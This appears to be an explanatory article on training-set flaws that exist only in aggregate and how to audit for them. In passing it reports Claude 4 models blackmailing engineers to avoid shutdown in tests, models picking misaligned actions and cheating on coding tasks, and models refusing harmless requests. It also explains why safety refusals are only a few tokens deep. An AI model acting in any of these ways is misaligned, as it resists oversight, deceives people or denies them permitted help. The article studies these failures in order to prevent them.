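# Training set properties that exist only in aggregate and how to audit for them

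## What an aggregate property of a training set is

When asked "Is 5+8=13?", the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 replies, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." The wording of the question triggers the denial. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked the model about a similar sum in several dozen wordings, twenty times each. It denied the sum every time they asked "Is 2+5=7?" but never when they asked "2+5=7?"

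Models can pick up habits like this from features of their training data that can't be seen in any single example. Haiku's training data is not public, so the origin of this habit is uncertain. The Allen Institute for AI did release the training data for its open model Tülu 3, and Murray and colleagues traced several similar failures to the make-up of that data.

An aggregate property of a training set is a feature of the whole set that nobody can judge from a single example, such as a proportion, a repetition or a correlation. It is an aggregate flaw if it teaches the model something its makers did not intend. Auditing for aggregate flaws before training means counting, running statistical tests, clustering the data, having language models read it, or taking measurements inside a model. Missing one can be harmful. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt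 and colleagues, 2026) cites a business-skills dataset that was used to train Claude Opus 4.7. The dataset looked like ordinary training material, but it made the model more dishonest, which was discovered only after the model's release.

### Where the data enters

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). In pretraining, the longest stage, it learns to predict each token of a very large body of text from the tokens before it. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) describes the aim as learning the distribution that the text comes from. Mid-training follows, on a smaller selection with a higher proportion of mathematics, code and instructions, though general text usually stays in the mixture. The term "mid-training" has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out.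 *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of mid-training for the open model of the same name.

Post-training turns the result into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with the responses it should give. In the notation of Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a set of MIT lecture notes, SFT adjusts the model to maximise

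Σᵢ log Pr(rᵢ | pᵢ),

where rᵢ is the response to prompt pᵢ and the sum runs over every example in the set. Because it is a sum, a slight push that recurs in very many rows can outweigh a strong push in a few. Preference data consists of pairs of responses to one prompt, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on such pairs, raising the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model to score them. Many models then go through reinforcement learning, in which they generate their own responses and training rewards the good ones.

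Developers build a post-training mix by combining separately made datasets, each with its own purpose. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) reproduces the Olmo 3 recipe, with 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. WildChat, a collection of conversations, supplies 302,406 of the SFT examples, a tool-use dataset supplies 227,579, and another dataset supplies 69. Developers may also repeat data to give it more weight. Reading a single example doesn't reveal any of these choices.

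Four tools for inspecting data recur in the literature. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Murray and colleagues use embeddings of 4,096 numbers each, and "informal tone" and "casual register" fall in the same group. Activations are the internal numerical states of a model as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks activations into many separate features, which a person can often describe in words. An LLM judge is a language model that scores or labels text by a written rubric. Ye and colleagues' judge, for example, gives a response one of four scores between 0 and 1 for how clearly it shows a given behaviour.

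### A working definition

As a working definition, a flaw is aggregate if every example in the flawed set could also stand, without objection, in a sound set.

Suppose that 95 of every 100 restaurant recommendations in an SFT set name an Italian restaurant, and that each recommendation is good. The flaw is the proportion of Italian restaurants, so adding enough rows that recommend Thai, Ethiopian and Peruvian restaurants fixes the set without removing any of the original rows.

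This is why per-example filters, the most common kind of check, miss such flaws. A per-example filter decides whether to keep each row by looking at that row alone, so its decision doesn't depend on the rest of the set. By definition, every row in a set with an aggregate flaw also belongs in some sound set. A filter that keeps every row of every sound set will therefore keep the whole flawed set, and one that drops any of the flawed set's rows will also drop that row from a sound set where it belongs. A stricter or more sophisticated filter has the same problem, because the missing information is in the other rows.

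The argument covers only what the filter can detect by itself. Someone who totals its verdicts, for example by counting the rows that recommend an Italian restaurant, has a statistic about the whole set and will see the skew. Once someone knows about a flaw, a row-by-row rule may also be a good way to remove it, such as deleting a phrase wherever it occurs.

Reading a handful of rows together does little to reveal an aggregate property. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026), the research behind the MIT lecture, notes that most interpretability methods examine individual datapoints, often by selecting a few and feeding them to an LLM judge. Suppose a phrase should occur in 1 per cent of rows but occurs in 5 per cent. A random sample of ten rows will contain no instance of it about 60 per cent of the time if drawn from the flawed set, and about 90 per cent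 of the time if drawn from a sound one. A judge with only ten rows can therefore hardly tell the two sets apart, however well it reads.

### Five kinds, and the rows that are missing

The rows in this table are invented. Each is unobjectionable by itself.

| Kind | One row of data | What only the whole set shows |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed proportion | A user wants a book for a long flight; the response suggests a science-fiction novel. | Seven in ten book suggestions are science fiction. |
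| Repeated structure | A response explains how yeast makes bread rise and closes with a question to the user. | Nearly every explanation closes with a question. |
| Correlation between cue and behaviour | The prompt "whats the capital of peru" gets the response "Lima." | Prompts without capital letters always get very short answers, and other prompts almost never do. |
| Joint implication | A response mentions that the doctor comes over on the first ferry. | Ferry times, tides and shop names across the set together place the speaker on one particular island, which no row names. |
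| Faint tilt | A response continues a list of numbers with 318, 552 and 907. | Each continuation is very slightly more probable from a model that prefers owls to other animals. |

The kinds overlap. For example, a closing phrase that appears only after one type of prompt is both a repeated structure and a correlation. The labels are useful mainly because each kind needs a different audit. An auditor can find a skewed proportion by counting one feature, if they think to count it. Finding a correlation requires counting two features together, such as capital letters and answer length, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly as features are added. Counting surface features may not be enough to find a joint implication, because someone has to draw the inference.

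When a bias is slight, a reader may see no sign of it in any row. Suppose a row is 0.1 per cent more probable if its source prefers owls than if it does not. One such row is almost worthless as evidence, but ten thousand of them are together about 22,000 times (1.001^10,000) more probable if the source prefers owls. Aden-Ali and colleagues describe a corresponding effect in training, where most examples have a small positive or negative correlation with any given behaviour, even one unrelated to their content, and the effects of many selected positive examples can add up to produce it.

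An aggregate flaw can also be an absence. In the lower-case prompts example, the set has no lower-case prompt with a long answer, and someone could read every row without coming across the problem. Murray and colleagues consider this typical of post-training data, which shows that a behaviour should occur but "rarely specifies the full boundary of when".

Anthropic's own safety training had a gap of this kind. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes took actions such as blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether the training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour or whether the behaviour had spread from other parts of the data, and came to believe that a gap in the data was largely responsible. The vast majority of the data meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary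 chat, with no examples of the model using software tools. Misaligned behaviour in the tests fell substantially when the team added tool definitions to its harmlessness training environments and made the system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) more varied. The users' requests had not changed, and the tools did not help answer them. Because the team made both changes at once, the result does not isolate the effect of the tools, but it is what one would expect if the gap in the data caused the problem.

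### Why models learn them

Training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data. Take a context that occurs many times in the set, and let p(y) be the share of those occurrences in which y comes next. If the model assigns y the probability q(y), its average log loss (also known as cross-entropy) in that context is

L(q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the data, which the model cannot change. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p; it is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The loss is therefore smallest when the model reproduces the conditional frequencies exactly. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) states this as a proposition and adds that no real model reaches the optimum, because optimisation, data and model capacity are limited.

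In Tülu 3's data, 93 per cent of responses to one type of two-part mathematics problem include the phrase "I hope it is correct". A model that gives the phrase a probability of 0.93 has an average loss of 0.25 (in natural logarithms) on the choice between including it and leaving it out. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.99 it is 0.33, so training penalises the model for using the phrase too rarely or too often. The phrase is pointless, but that does not affect the loss. Murray and colleagues trained models on different blends of these rows with and without the phrase, and how often the models produced it varied with the blend. When the data contained no such rows, the models never produced the phrase.

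A model may do worse than match the frequencies in its training data. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) shows mathematically that the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can magnify small differences in frequency into disproportionate ones. The analysis concerns recommender systems, so it is only a reason for caution about language models.

Frequencies in the training set determine what the model learns to output only for contexts that recur, and most prompts in real use are new. The model has to treat a new prompt as similar to some of those in its training data, and the data may leave open which similarity counts. If every simple question in a set is in lower case and every hard one has capitals, then "be brief when the question is simple" and "be brief when there are no capitals" fit the set equally well, and log loss on that set cannot distinguish them. The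 two rules lead to different responses when a simple question is correctly capitalized. For example, after training on rebuttals of false invention claims, Tülu 3 outputs a denial that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when the question has the same format.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training process underspecified when many distinct models would do equally well on held-out data of the same kind. It argues that a process sensitive only to that performance chooses among them arbitrarily. In language models, the choice may be less arbitrary than it looks from the fine-tuning data. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on different documents about their intended values.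 An auditor who has only the fine-tuning set can sometimes see that it fits more than one rule, but may be unable to tell which rule a given model will learn.

### What falls outside the definition

A fault that a reader can find in a single row is not an aggregate property, however many rows have it. A reader can reject a row that gives 5+8 as 14, or one with instructions for making a poison, without seeing the rest of the set. Tülu 3's data contains many rows that answer a reasonable question with a piece of fiction. In one, a user asks how to interest a child in reading and receives a story about a boy named Alex. On some simple questions, about 8 per cent of the trained model's replies are unwanted fiction. The problem is systematic and its effect is serious, but a competent reader would have rejected any one of those rows on its own. Training on insecure code can make a model misbehave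 far beyond programming. A reader couldn't tell from any single row how far the damage will spread, but each row would still fail a security review.

A shift between training and deployment is a mismatch between the data and the world. For example, if prices rise after a dataset is complete, a model trained on it gives the old prices, even though the data may have been sound at the time. An aggregate flaw needs no such change. Tülu 3 adds its hopeful phrase to problems just like those in its training data. D'Amour and colleagues offer a way to tell underspecification from a mismatch. Two identically trained models should show the same defects in deployment if a mismatch is to blame, but can differ if the cause is underspecification. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) also treats the two as distinct modes of failure. An aggregate flaw is harder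 to distinguish from a shift when the flaw is an absence. Claude 4's chat-heavy safety data had a gap that mattered because people had begun to use the models as agents, so both descriptions apply.

The definition is harder to apply to a mild bias that an expert can only just detect in each row. For example, 10,000 summaries of product reviews might each be slightly too kind to one manufacturer. An expert shown a single summary can tell whether it comes from the biased set or a fair one with 55 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Nobody would discard a summary on that basis, since a fair set also contains some kind ones, so the flaw counts as aggregate. Yet the expert's verdicts carry information. Over 10,000 summaries, about 5,500 verdicts would be correct, compared with 5,000 expected by chance, a gap of ten standard deviations if the verdicts are independent. If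 the expert were right 95 per cent of the time, one would reject the rows, and the flaw would no longer be aggregate.

The boundary therefore depends on who is reading and on how much bias is enough for them to object. Readers differ widely, at least in judging whole datasets. Ye and colleagues tested this on 64 datasets with side effects and found that in 63 per cent of trials, machine-learning researchers could predict a behaviour that the data induces, against 50 per cent by chance. A frontier language model did so in 86 per cent. In borderline cases, it makes sense to keep the score that a filter gives each row as well as the decision to keep or drop it. If the filter drops rows that score above 70 out of 100, and a biased chunk averages 20 where comparable chunks average 10, the filter may drop nothing, but the difference in averages is easy to see.

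## Skewed proportions and repeated structures

Skewed proportions and repeated structures both concern how often something occurs. Models learn both, though researchers disagree about how much of the effect remains after later training.

### Writing about AI in pretraining data

The web holds a great deal of writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, from science fiction to safety research. None of these documents is a problem on its own. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether the amount of such writing affects how a model behaves when a prompt casts it as an AI assistant. It compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mid-training. The first model received the unfiltered text. For the second, the team used a list of blocked terms, which flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, to remove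 most discussion of AI, and replaced it with other text from the same corpus. The other two received the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total and imitated news articles, research papers, film plots and other ordinary genres. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems taking a misaligned action in a high-stakes situation, and the other's described them taking the aligned action.

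The team then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. The misaligned action always had some appeal, such as avoiding a shutdown. For 2,671 questions, based on articles and similar sources, the synthetic documents covered similar situations. The team wrote no synthetic documents for the other 1,503, which it based on textbook material. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices the models made before any post-training.

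| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Unfiltered, plus 1% on misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| Unfiltered, plus 1% on aligned AI | 9 | 6 |

Adding documents about aligned AI had a much larger effect than adding documents about misaligned AI, which made no difference on the held-out questions. Most of the influence towards misalignment may already have come from the web, since removing discussion of AI lowered the score considerably. The fall from 40 to 6 per cent on the held-out questions shows that the model had not simply memorised the right answer to each situation, although those questions had the same format and dealt with similar risks.

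All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on unfiltered text. The harm from documents about misaligned AI did not last, and the model trained with them ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one, perhaps because early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to train away. Timing made little difference to the finished models, which scored 13.2 per cent when documents about aligned AI were spread throughout training and 15.2 per cent when they were confined to an extra stage of about 1 per cent at the end. The team had the resources for only one run per condition and tested the models only on two-way choices.

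In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. OpenAI trained one version on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then received supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. OpenAI left out safety training so that it could not hide or amplify the documents' effect.

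The three versions ranked in the expected order on the original questions, with smaller gaps. This order did not hold on tests that were less similar to the documents. The two document-trained versions differed on only two of seven chat tests on topics such as deception and blackmail, and the version trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved better on one of those two. The three versions' average scores did not differ significantly on tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks it could pass only by cheating.

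Both studies found that training on such documents changes a model's answers to questions that resemble the documents. More surprisingly, both found that training on documents about misbehaving AI can leave the finished model better behaved than training on no extra documents. OpenAI suggests that documents about good and bad AI conduct both make alignment more salient to the model. If so, the total share of text about AI conduct has an effect separate from the balance between good and bad conduct, and an auditor who measures only the balance will miss it.

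The papers differ on whether the effect outlasts post-training in a form that matters in practice. Their results don't directly contradict each other, because *Alignment Pretraining* had no chat or agentic tests. It also used over ten times as many tokens of synthetic text in its main runs, and its post-training included no reinforcement learning. Any of these differences could explain the gap in the results.

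The timing of the documents may matter too. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections on values into about 10 per cent of pretraining documents. The reflections made up only 0.55 per cent of the tokens. Some models were trained on them throughout pretraining, and others only at the end. On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the models trained on them throughout chose the risky option less often. The difference was about 4 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points at 3 billion, though the larger models also had five times as much training data. Late insertion was enough to make the models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training). Two sizes are weak evidence of a trend, but the result gives some reason to doubt that late insertion always works as well.

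### How few rows can outweigh the rest

A small share of fine-tuning data can reverse what a model learned from far more text. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In later tests where the charter and profit conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the team repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2 per cent) replaced by ones in which profit took priority over the charter, the model followed the charter 13 per cent of the time.

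This is less strange than it sounds, because the 164 replacements, though only 2 per cent of the fine-tuning rows, were the only ones that favoured one motive over the other. For an auditor, the useful denominator is often the number of rows that bear on a question, which may be a tiny part of the set. Talking to the model would not have revealed the problem, because in ordinary chat it discussed and endorsed the charter about as often after the change as before.

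### Shares that a fine-tuned model reproduces

Fine-tuned models can reproduce the proportions in their data closely enough for an outsider to estimate them using a technique called property inference. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each model on conversations between patients and doctors, with women making up 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the patients. They gave each model three openings such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", collected 2,000 continuations of each opening, and used GPT-4o to label the patient's sex.

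When Llama 3, an open model from Meta, was trained to predict the whole conversation, the share of women in its output was on average within 1.4 percentage points of the true share, whether that was 30, 50 or 70 per cent. When it was trained to predict only the doctor's replies, as SFT normally does, the average error was 24 points at 30 per cent, 6 points at 50 per cent and 14 points at 70 per cent. Patients usually reveal their sex in their own messages, which the model no longer had to predict, so it kept more of its earlier behaviour. Before fine-tuning, about 63 per cent of its invented patients were women.

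Diagnoses come up in both the patient's message and the doctor's reply, and the method worked fairly well for them whether the model was trained on replies or on whole conversations. Mental disorders featured in 5.1 per cent of the conversations. The estimate from Llama 3 was off by 3.5 points before fine-tuning, 1.4 after training on replies and 0.6 after training on whole conversations. Childbirth was harder to estimate. It featured in 10.6 per cent of conversations, but the model hardly ever mentioned it before fine-tuning (0.3 per cent), and the estimate was still off by 4.6 points after training on whole conversations. Huang and colleagues suspect that earlier safety training had suppressed the subject.

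These results fit the account of log loss in the previous section. Training moves a model's output from its starting point towards the frequencies in the data, but only for text that the model learns to predict. An auditor should therefore measure proportions in the responses separately from those in the prompts. Two models trained on the same set may also end up with different proportions if their outputs were very different before training.

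The work treats this as a threat to confidentiality, since a hospital, for example, may not want to reveal how many of its patients have a given condition. But this is also useful to anyone who has a model but not its training data. In one test, five hundred samples brought the average error below 2 points. Asking the model directly for the figure generally worked much worse.

### Duplicates and near-duplicates

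Each repetition of a text in a training set gives it more weight. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found a 61-word sentence about wedding ideas 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages that had already undergone some deduplication. They classed 3 per cent of C4's pages and almost 14 per cent of the articles in RealNews, a news collection, as near-duplicates. Many of the pages came from templates, such as flight advertisements that differ only in their cities and dates. One group of near-duplicates in C4 had 250,933 members.

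When a model trained on such data generated text without a prompt, more than 1 per cent of its output was copied verbatim from the training data. Deduplication cut this about tenfold without making the model worse at predicting new text. Passages repeated with small changes in wording also add to memorisation. *Merlin* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, which found that these near-duplicates contribute about 0.8 times as much as exact duplicates.

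Duplicates also affect what a model learns from the rest of its data. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) drew 90 per cent of the training tokens from unique text and 10 per cent from a smaller pool that they repeated. Repeating 0.1 per cent of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters perform about as well as one half its size. Repeating a larger pool a few times, or a tiny pool very many times, did much less damage. The team hypothesised that between these extremes the model is just able to memorise the repeated text, but uses much of its capacity to do so. Repetition especially damaged the ability to copy a passage from earlier in the prompt. With 3 per cent repeated data, models copied only as well as models with a third of their parameters, while their general performance matched that of a model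 at most 15 per cent smaller.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, updated this work by scaling the amount of training data with the size of the model, as developers now do. They kept the repeated share at 10 per cent and expressed the damage as wasted computation:

compute-equivalent loss = 1 − C*(L) / C.

C is the computation the run used, L is the loss it reached, and C*(L) is the computation a run without repeats would have needed to reach the same loss. At the worst repeat count, training a model with 344 million parameters wasted about a third of the computation. This waste is easy to overlook on an ordinary loss curve because the worst repeat counts raised the loss by only 1 to 4 per cent across the experiments.

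The worst repeat count was about 1,400 for a model with 34 million parameters and about 155 for one ten times larger. The fitted formula is 2.3 × 10¹⁰ × N^−0.96, where N is the number of parameters. Chudnovsky and colleagues recognise that the formula must eventually fail as models grow, and above roughly 60 billion parameters it gives less than one repeat. Even so, the trend means that when a dataset passes an audit for a small model, the result may not be valid for a large one.

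Yet repeating data is often sensible. When good text is scarce, developers train on the whole corpus more than once, and each pass is called an epoch. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of a repeated token as

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U),

where U is the number of unique tokens, D is the number of training tokens including repeats, and U_eq is the amount of fresh data that would give the same loss in a single pass. A value of 1 means that repeats are as good as fresh text, and 0 means that they are worthless. For the second epoch, η was between 0.87 and 1.02. It fell to one half after four or five epochs when models had up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs when they had 300.

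The arrangement of repeats matters as well as their number. Chai and Xiong found that, for the same number of repeats, concentrating them on fewer samples raised the loss, and so did replaying one block of data several times in a row. Predictable text also lost its value faster when repeated. A report that 10 per cent of a set is duplicated is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many times each item recurs and when the copies appear in training.

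### Sameness in model-written data

Two documents can repeat each other without sharing a phrase. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi et al., 2026) compared the gradients of documents, the directions in which each would change a model's parameters. In weak models, the gradients mainly reflected surface features such as language and capitalization. As models got stronger, the gradients of a document and its translation became more similar, so translations acted more like duplicates.

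They derive a formula for how many independent documents a set is worth. If n documents express K equally common meanings, the effective number is about

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K),

where ρ runs from 0, for a model that treats documents with the same meaning as unrelated, to 1, for a model that treats them as identical. Suppose a set has 10 million documents but only 1 million meanings. It is worth about 5 million documents to a model with ρ = 0.1, and about 1.7 million to one with ρ = 0.5. The dataset has not changed, but the stronger model gets less from it.

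Model-written data seems especially prone to paraphrased duplicates. As a corpus grows, each document's nearest neighbour in embedding space gets closer, at first along a predictable curve and then faster. In a fully synthetic corpus of 44 million documents, this acceleration began at about a tenth of the corpus size at which it began in filtered web text. In their controlled experiments, Kazdan and colleagues couldn't train models large enough to recognise shared meanings, so they measured the effect on training using exact copies instead. They describe this as a worst case, so the harm from paraphrased duplicates is less certain than their existence.

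Alignment data is often model-written and can be extremely repetitive in this sense. *Alignment Pretraining* used about 7.5 million documents on aligned AI to cover 2,671 questions, or about 2,800 documents per question. If each question counts as one meaning and ρ is 0.1, the formula gives an equivalent of about 27,000 independent documents. This much repetition may be a good way to instil a single disposition, and the experiment worked, though it would be a poor way to teach facts about the world. But any mannerism or unstated assumption that the documents share will recur as often as the intended lesson.

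### Refusals that all begin alike

Safety training has produced an especially consequential repetition in how models begin their refusals. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a version of Google's Gemma began 96.7 per cent with "I am unable". Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that such openings make a shortcut possible in safety training.

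In SFT, each token of a refusal adds its own loss, which depends on the request and the tokens before it. A pretrained model has already learned from ordinary text that a sentence beginning with an apology and "I cannot" rarely goes on to provide what someone asked for. Supplying that opening to the pretrained Llama 2, which had received no safety training, reduced the share of harmful responses from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent. Training can therefore produce refusals mainly by making the first few words more likely, and the loss creates little pressure to change the rest. Consistent with this explanation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the safety-trained and pretrained models on harmful answers was much higher at the first few tokens than later on.

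The model's safety then depends on how its response begins. If a response to a harmful request starts differently, training has done little to steer the later words. The data doesn't cover that situation, because people don't naturally write examples in which an assistant begins a harmful answer and then stops. Qi and colleagues added such examples, which moved the effect of training deeper into the response and often made the model more robust. A per-example filter would probably have deleted them, since each one opens with harmful text.

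The shortcut doesn't prove that uniform training data caused the uniform refusals, because reinforcement learning can have the same result. A model that always opens with a refusal never produces other openings for training to penalise. Kim and Kim (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Refuse without Refusal*. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the refusals, then tested the models on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon.

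When every safety response in its training data began with a stock refusal, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39 per cent of the harmless requests in one benchmark. Compliance rose to 60 per cent when the stock refusal came at the end, and to 71 per cent when the response only explained what was wrong with the request. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2 per cent on one test, but on another it rose from 2 to 6 per cent with explanations alone. Moving the refusal is the cleaner comparison, because removing it also changes what the response says. Neither edit shows how much of the tendency to refuse harmless requests comes from using the same words every time.

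The order of the examples, which can't be seen in any single row, can also affect how far into a response safety training takes effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared DPO on data arranged in stages with standard DPO. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe responses 2.7 times as strongly between their 20th and 100th tokens.

### Why some skew is wanted

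No mixture of training data is neutral. Training on the web's own balance of writing about AI gave a misalignment score of 45 per cent, and removing most of that writing gave 31 per cent. Neither score is a better estimate of how the model would behave if its data were unbiased. Whether a proportion is skewed depends on what the model is for. If a tenth of the training conversations were about childbirth, that would be odd for a general assistant and far too few for a maternity clinic's.

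Developers also skew data on purpose. Minder and colleagues added reflections to every document that a classifier rated as harmful, which together held 5.5 per cent of the tokens. They also added reflections to an equally large random sample of harmless documents, so that the model would not associate its new persona only with harmful material. Because harmless text was far more common in the corpus, a much smaller share of it received reflections. *FineWeb2* (2025) found that removing duplicates usually improved models, though by amounts that varied widely between languages. It then repeated some documents, using the number of duplicates as a guide, and this helped even in languages that had gained little or nothing from deduplication.

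A skew is therefore a flaw only relative to a stated aim. An auditor can't tell whether 70 per cent science fiction is too much until someone has decided what the recommendations are for. Some skews are still easy to judge, because hardly any developer wants to use a third of a model's computation on memorising the same few documents, or wants a model to recite a sentence about weddings. Others involve a trade-off. A developer might accept some false refusals because identical refusals are easy to check and give users a consistent answer.

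A developer who sets a target proportion also has to specify where it should hold. Suppose the developer wants 10 per cent of responses to be refusals, and the finished set has exactly 10 per cent. If every request containing the word "kill" gets a refusal, including harmless ones about killing weeds or a frozen computer program, the model will still learn to refuse those harmless requests.

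## Surface cues that become tied to a behaviour

A cue is a surface feature of a prompt or response, such as formal wording, length or LaTeX. A training set ties a cue to a behaviour when the behaviour is much more common in rows with the cue than in rows without it. The correlation is spurious if the cue is not the reason for the behaviour. For instance, the word "kill" may be more common in requests that the model refuses, but the reason to refuse them is that they are harmful.

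Statistics alone can't show that a correlation is spurious. Requests that mention Python usually get code in response, and they should.

### How a mix of chunks creates correlations

Combining chunks can create a correlation that none of them contains, so an auditor who checks each chunk separately would miss it. Suppose a coding chunk makes up 10 per cent of a mix. Code appears in 95 per cent of its responses and formal wording in 20 per cent of its prompts. In the rest of the mix, code appears in 2 per cent of responses and formal wording in 1 per cent of prompts. Within each part, formal wording and code are unrelated. In the combined set, however, formal prompts get code 66 per cent of the time and other prompts about 10 per cent of the time.

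More generally, if a cue and a behaviour are independent within every chunk, their covariance in the mix is

Σₖ wₖ (bₖ − b̄)(cₖ − c̄),

where wₖ is the share of the mix that comes from chunk k, bₖ and cₖ are the rates of the behaviour and the cue in that chunk, and b̄ and c̄ are their rates in the whole mix. The covariance is positive when the chunks with more of the behaviour also tend to have more of the cue. A chunk with a single purpose has an extreme rate of one behaviour, so any quirk in how its makers worded the prompts counts heavily.

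*Tulu 3* (2024) describes an SFT mix of 19 datasets, with 939,344 prompts in all. The team first built separate mixtures for each skill and kept the one that scored best on that skill, "ignoring other evaluations". They then merged the chosen mixtures and kept adjusting the result. This is a sensible way to raise scores, but it doesn't check whether the prompts for one skill differ from the others in some irrelevant way.

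Chunks also leave gaps, because the makers of a coding chunk have no reason to add a formally worded question about poetry with an answer in prose, although that example would show where writing code should stop. Murray and colleagues use the term "chunky post-training" for the result, in which a model learns the accidental correlations of the combined set along with the intended lessons. They distinguish it from the shortcuts long studied in classifiers, such as recognising an animal by the background of the photograph. A photograph has a correct label, but when an assistant should sympathise, contradict or write code is often a matter of judgement, and nobody has written down all the cases.

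The unintended feature can be a political slant as well as a pattern of wording. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, O'Riordan (2026) reports that training on Reddit financial advice with a right-wing skew shifted a model's political lean on unrelated topics.

### Searching for misplaced behaviour

Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) to find behaviours that a model shows in the wrong context. It only needs to send prompts and read responses, so it works on commercial models. The user supplies a rubric describing the failure, such as the model telling people they are wrong when they are right.

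SURF searches over attributes, which are short descriptions of a prompt, such as "The query is in Russian". The team had a language model extract these from the prompts in Tülu 3's SFT data. Each round of the search has five steps:

1. Draw up to five attributes at random and have a language model write a prompt that fits all of them. Do this about 360 times.
2. Send the prompts to the target model.
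3. Have an LLM judge score each response from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
4. Keep the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far, with their attributes.
5. Give each attribute a weight equal to the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have it, and use these weights for the next round's draw.

An attribute found in three kept prompts that scored 90, 80 and 75 has a weight of 245, the sum of those scores. It is about three times as likely to be drawn in the next round as an attribute found in a single prompt that scored 80. The search therefore moves towards combinations that cause failures, without anyone having to guess them. Scores usually level off after 5 to 15 rounds. Because separate runs settle on different kinds of prompt, the team typically ran 15 in parallel and pooled the best results.

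The team searched seven models for five misplaced behaviours. The table covers five of those models and four of the behaviours, and shows the percentage of the 75 prompts from each search that led to a violation.

| Model | Unneeded code | Analysis that ignores the user's other needs | Contradicting a correct user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 12 | 52 | 100 |
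| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 39 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 63 | 23 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 13 |
| Tülu 3 | 47 | 100 | 85 | 97 |

These figures measure how easily a search can find failures, and are only weak evidence of how often users encounter them. A search can try tens of thousands of prompts, so a score of 100 means only that all 75 prompts that survived the search produced the failure. The search rarely found the fifth behaviour, unwanted mathematics. It found none in the three Claude models and reached 24 per cent in Grok 4.1 mini. Either models have learned better when to use mathematics, or SURF is worse at finding that failure.

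Comparisons between the models are rough. The attributes came from Tülu 3's own training prompts, which may have helped the search find failures in that model. For rebuttals, Claude Opus 4.5 scored every model's responses, including its own. Its instructions also included a mistaken example, which counted it as a violation to tell a user, correctly, that Eli Whitney did not invent the light bulb.

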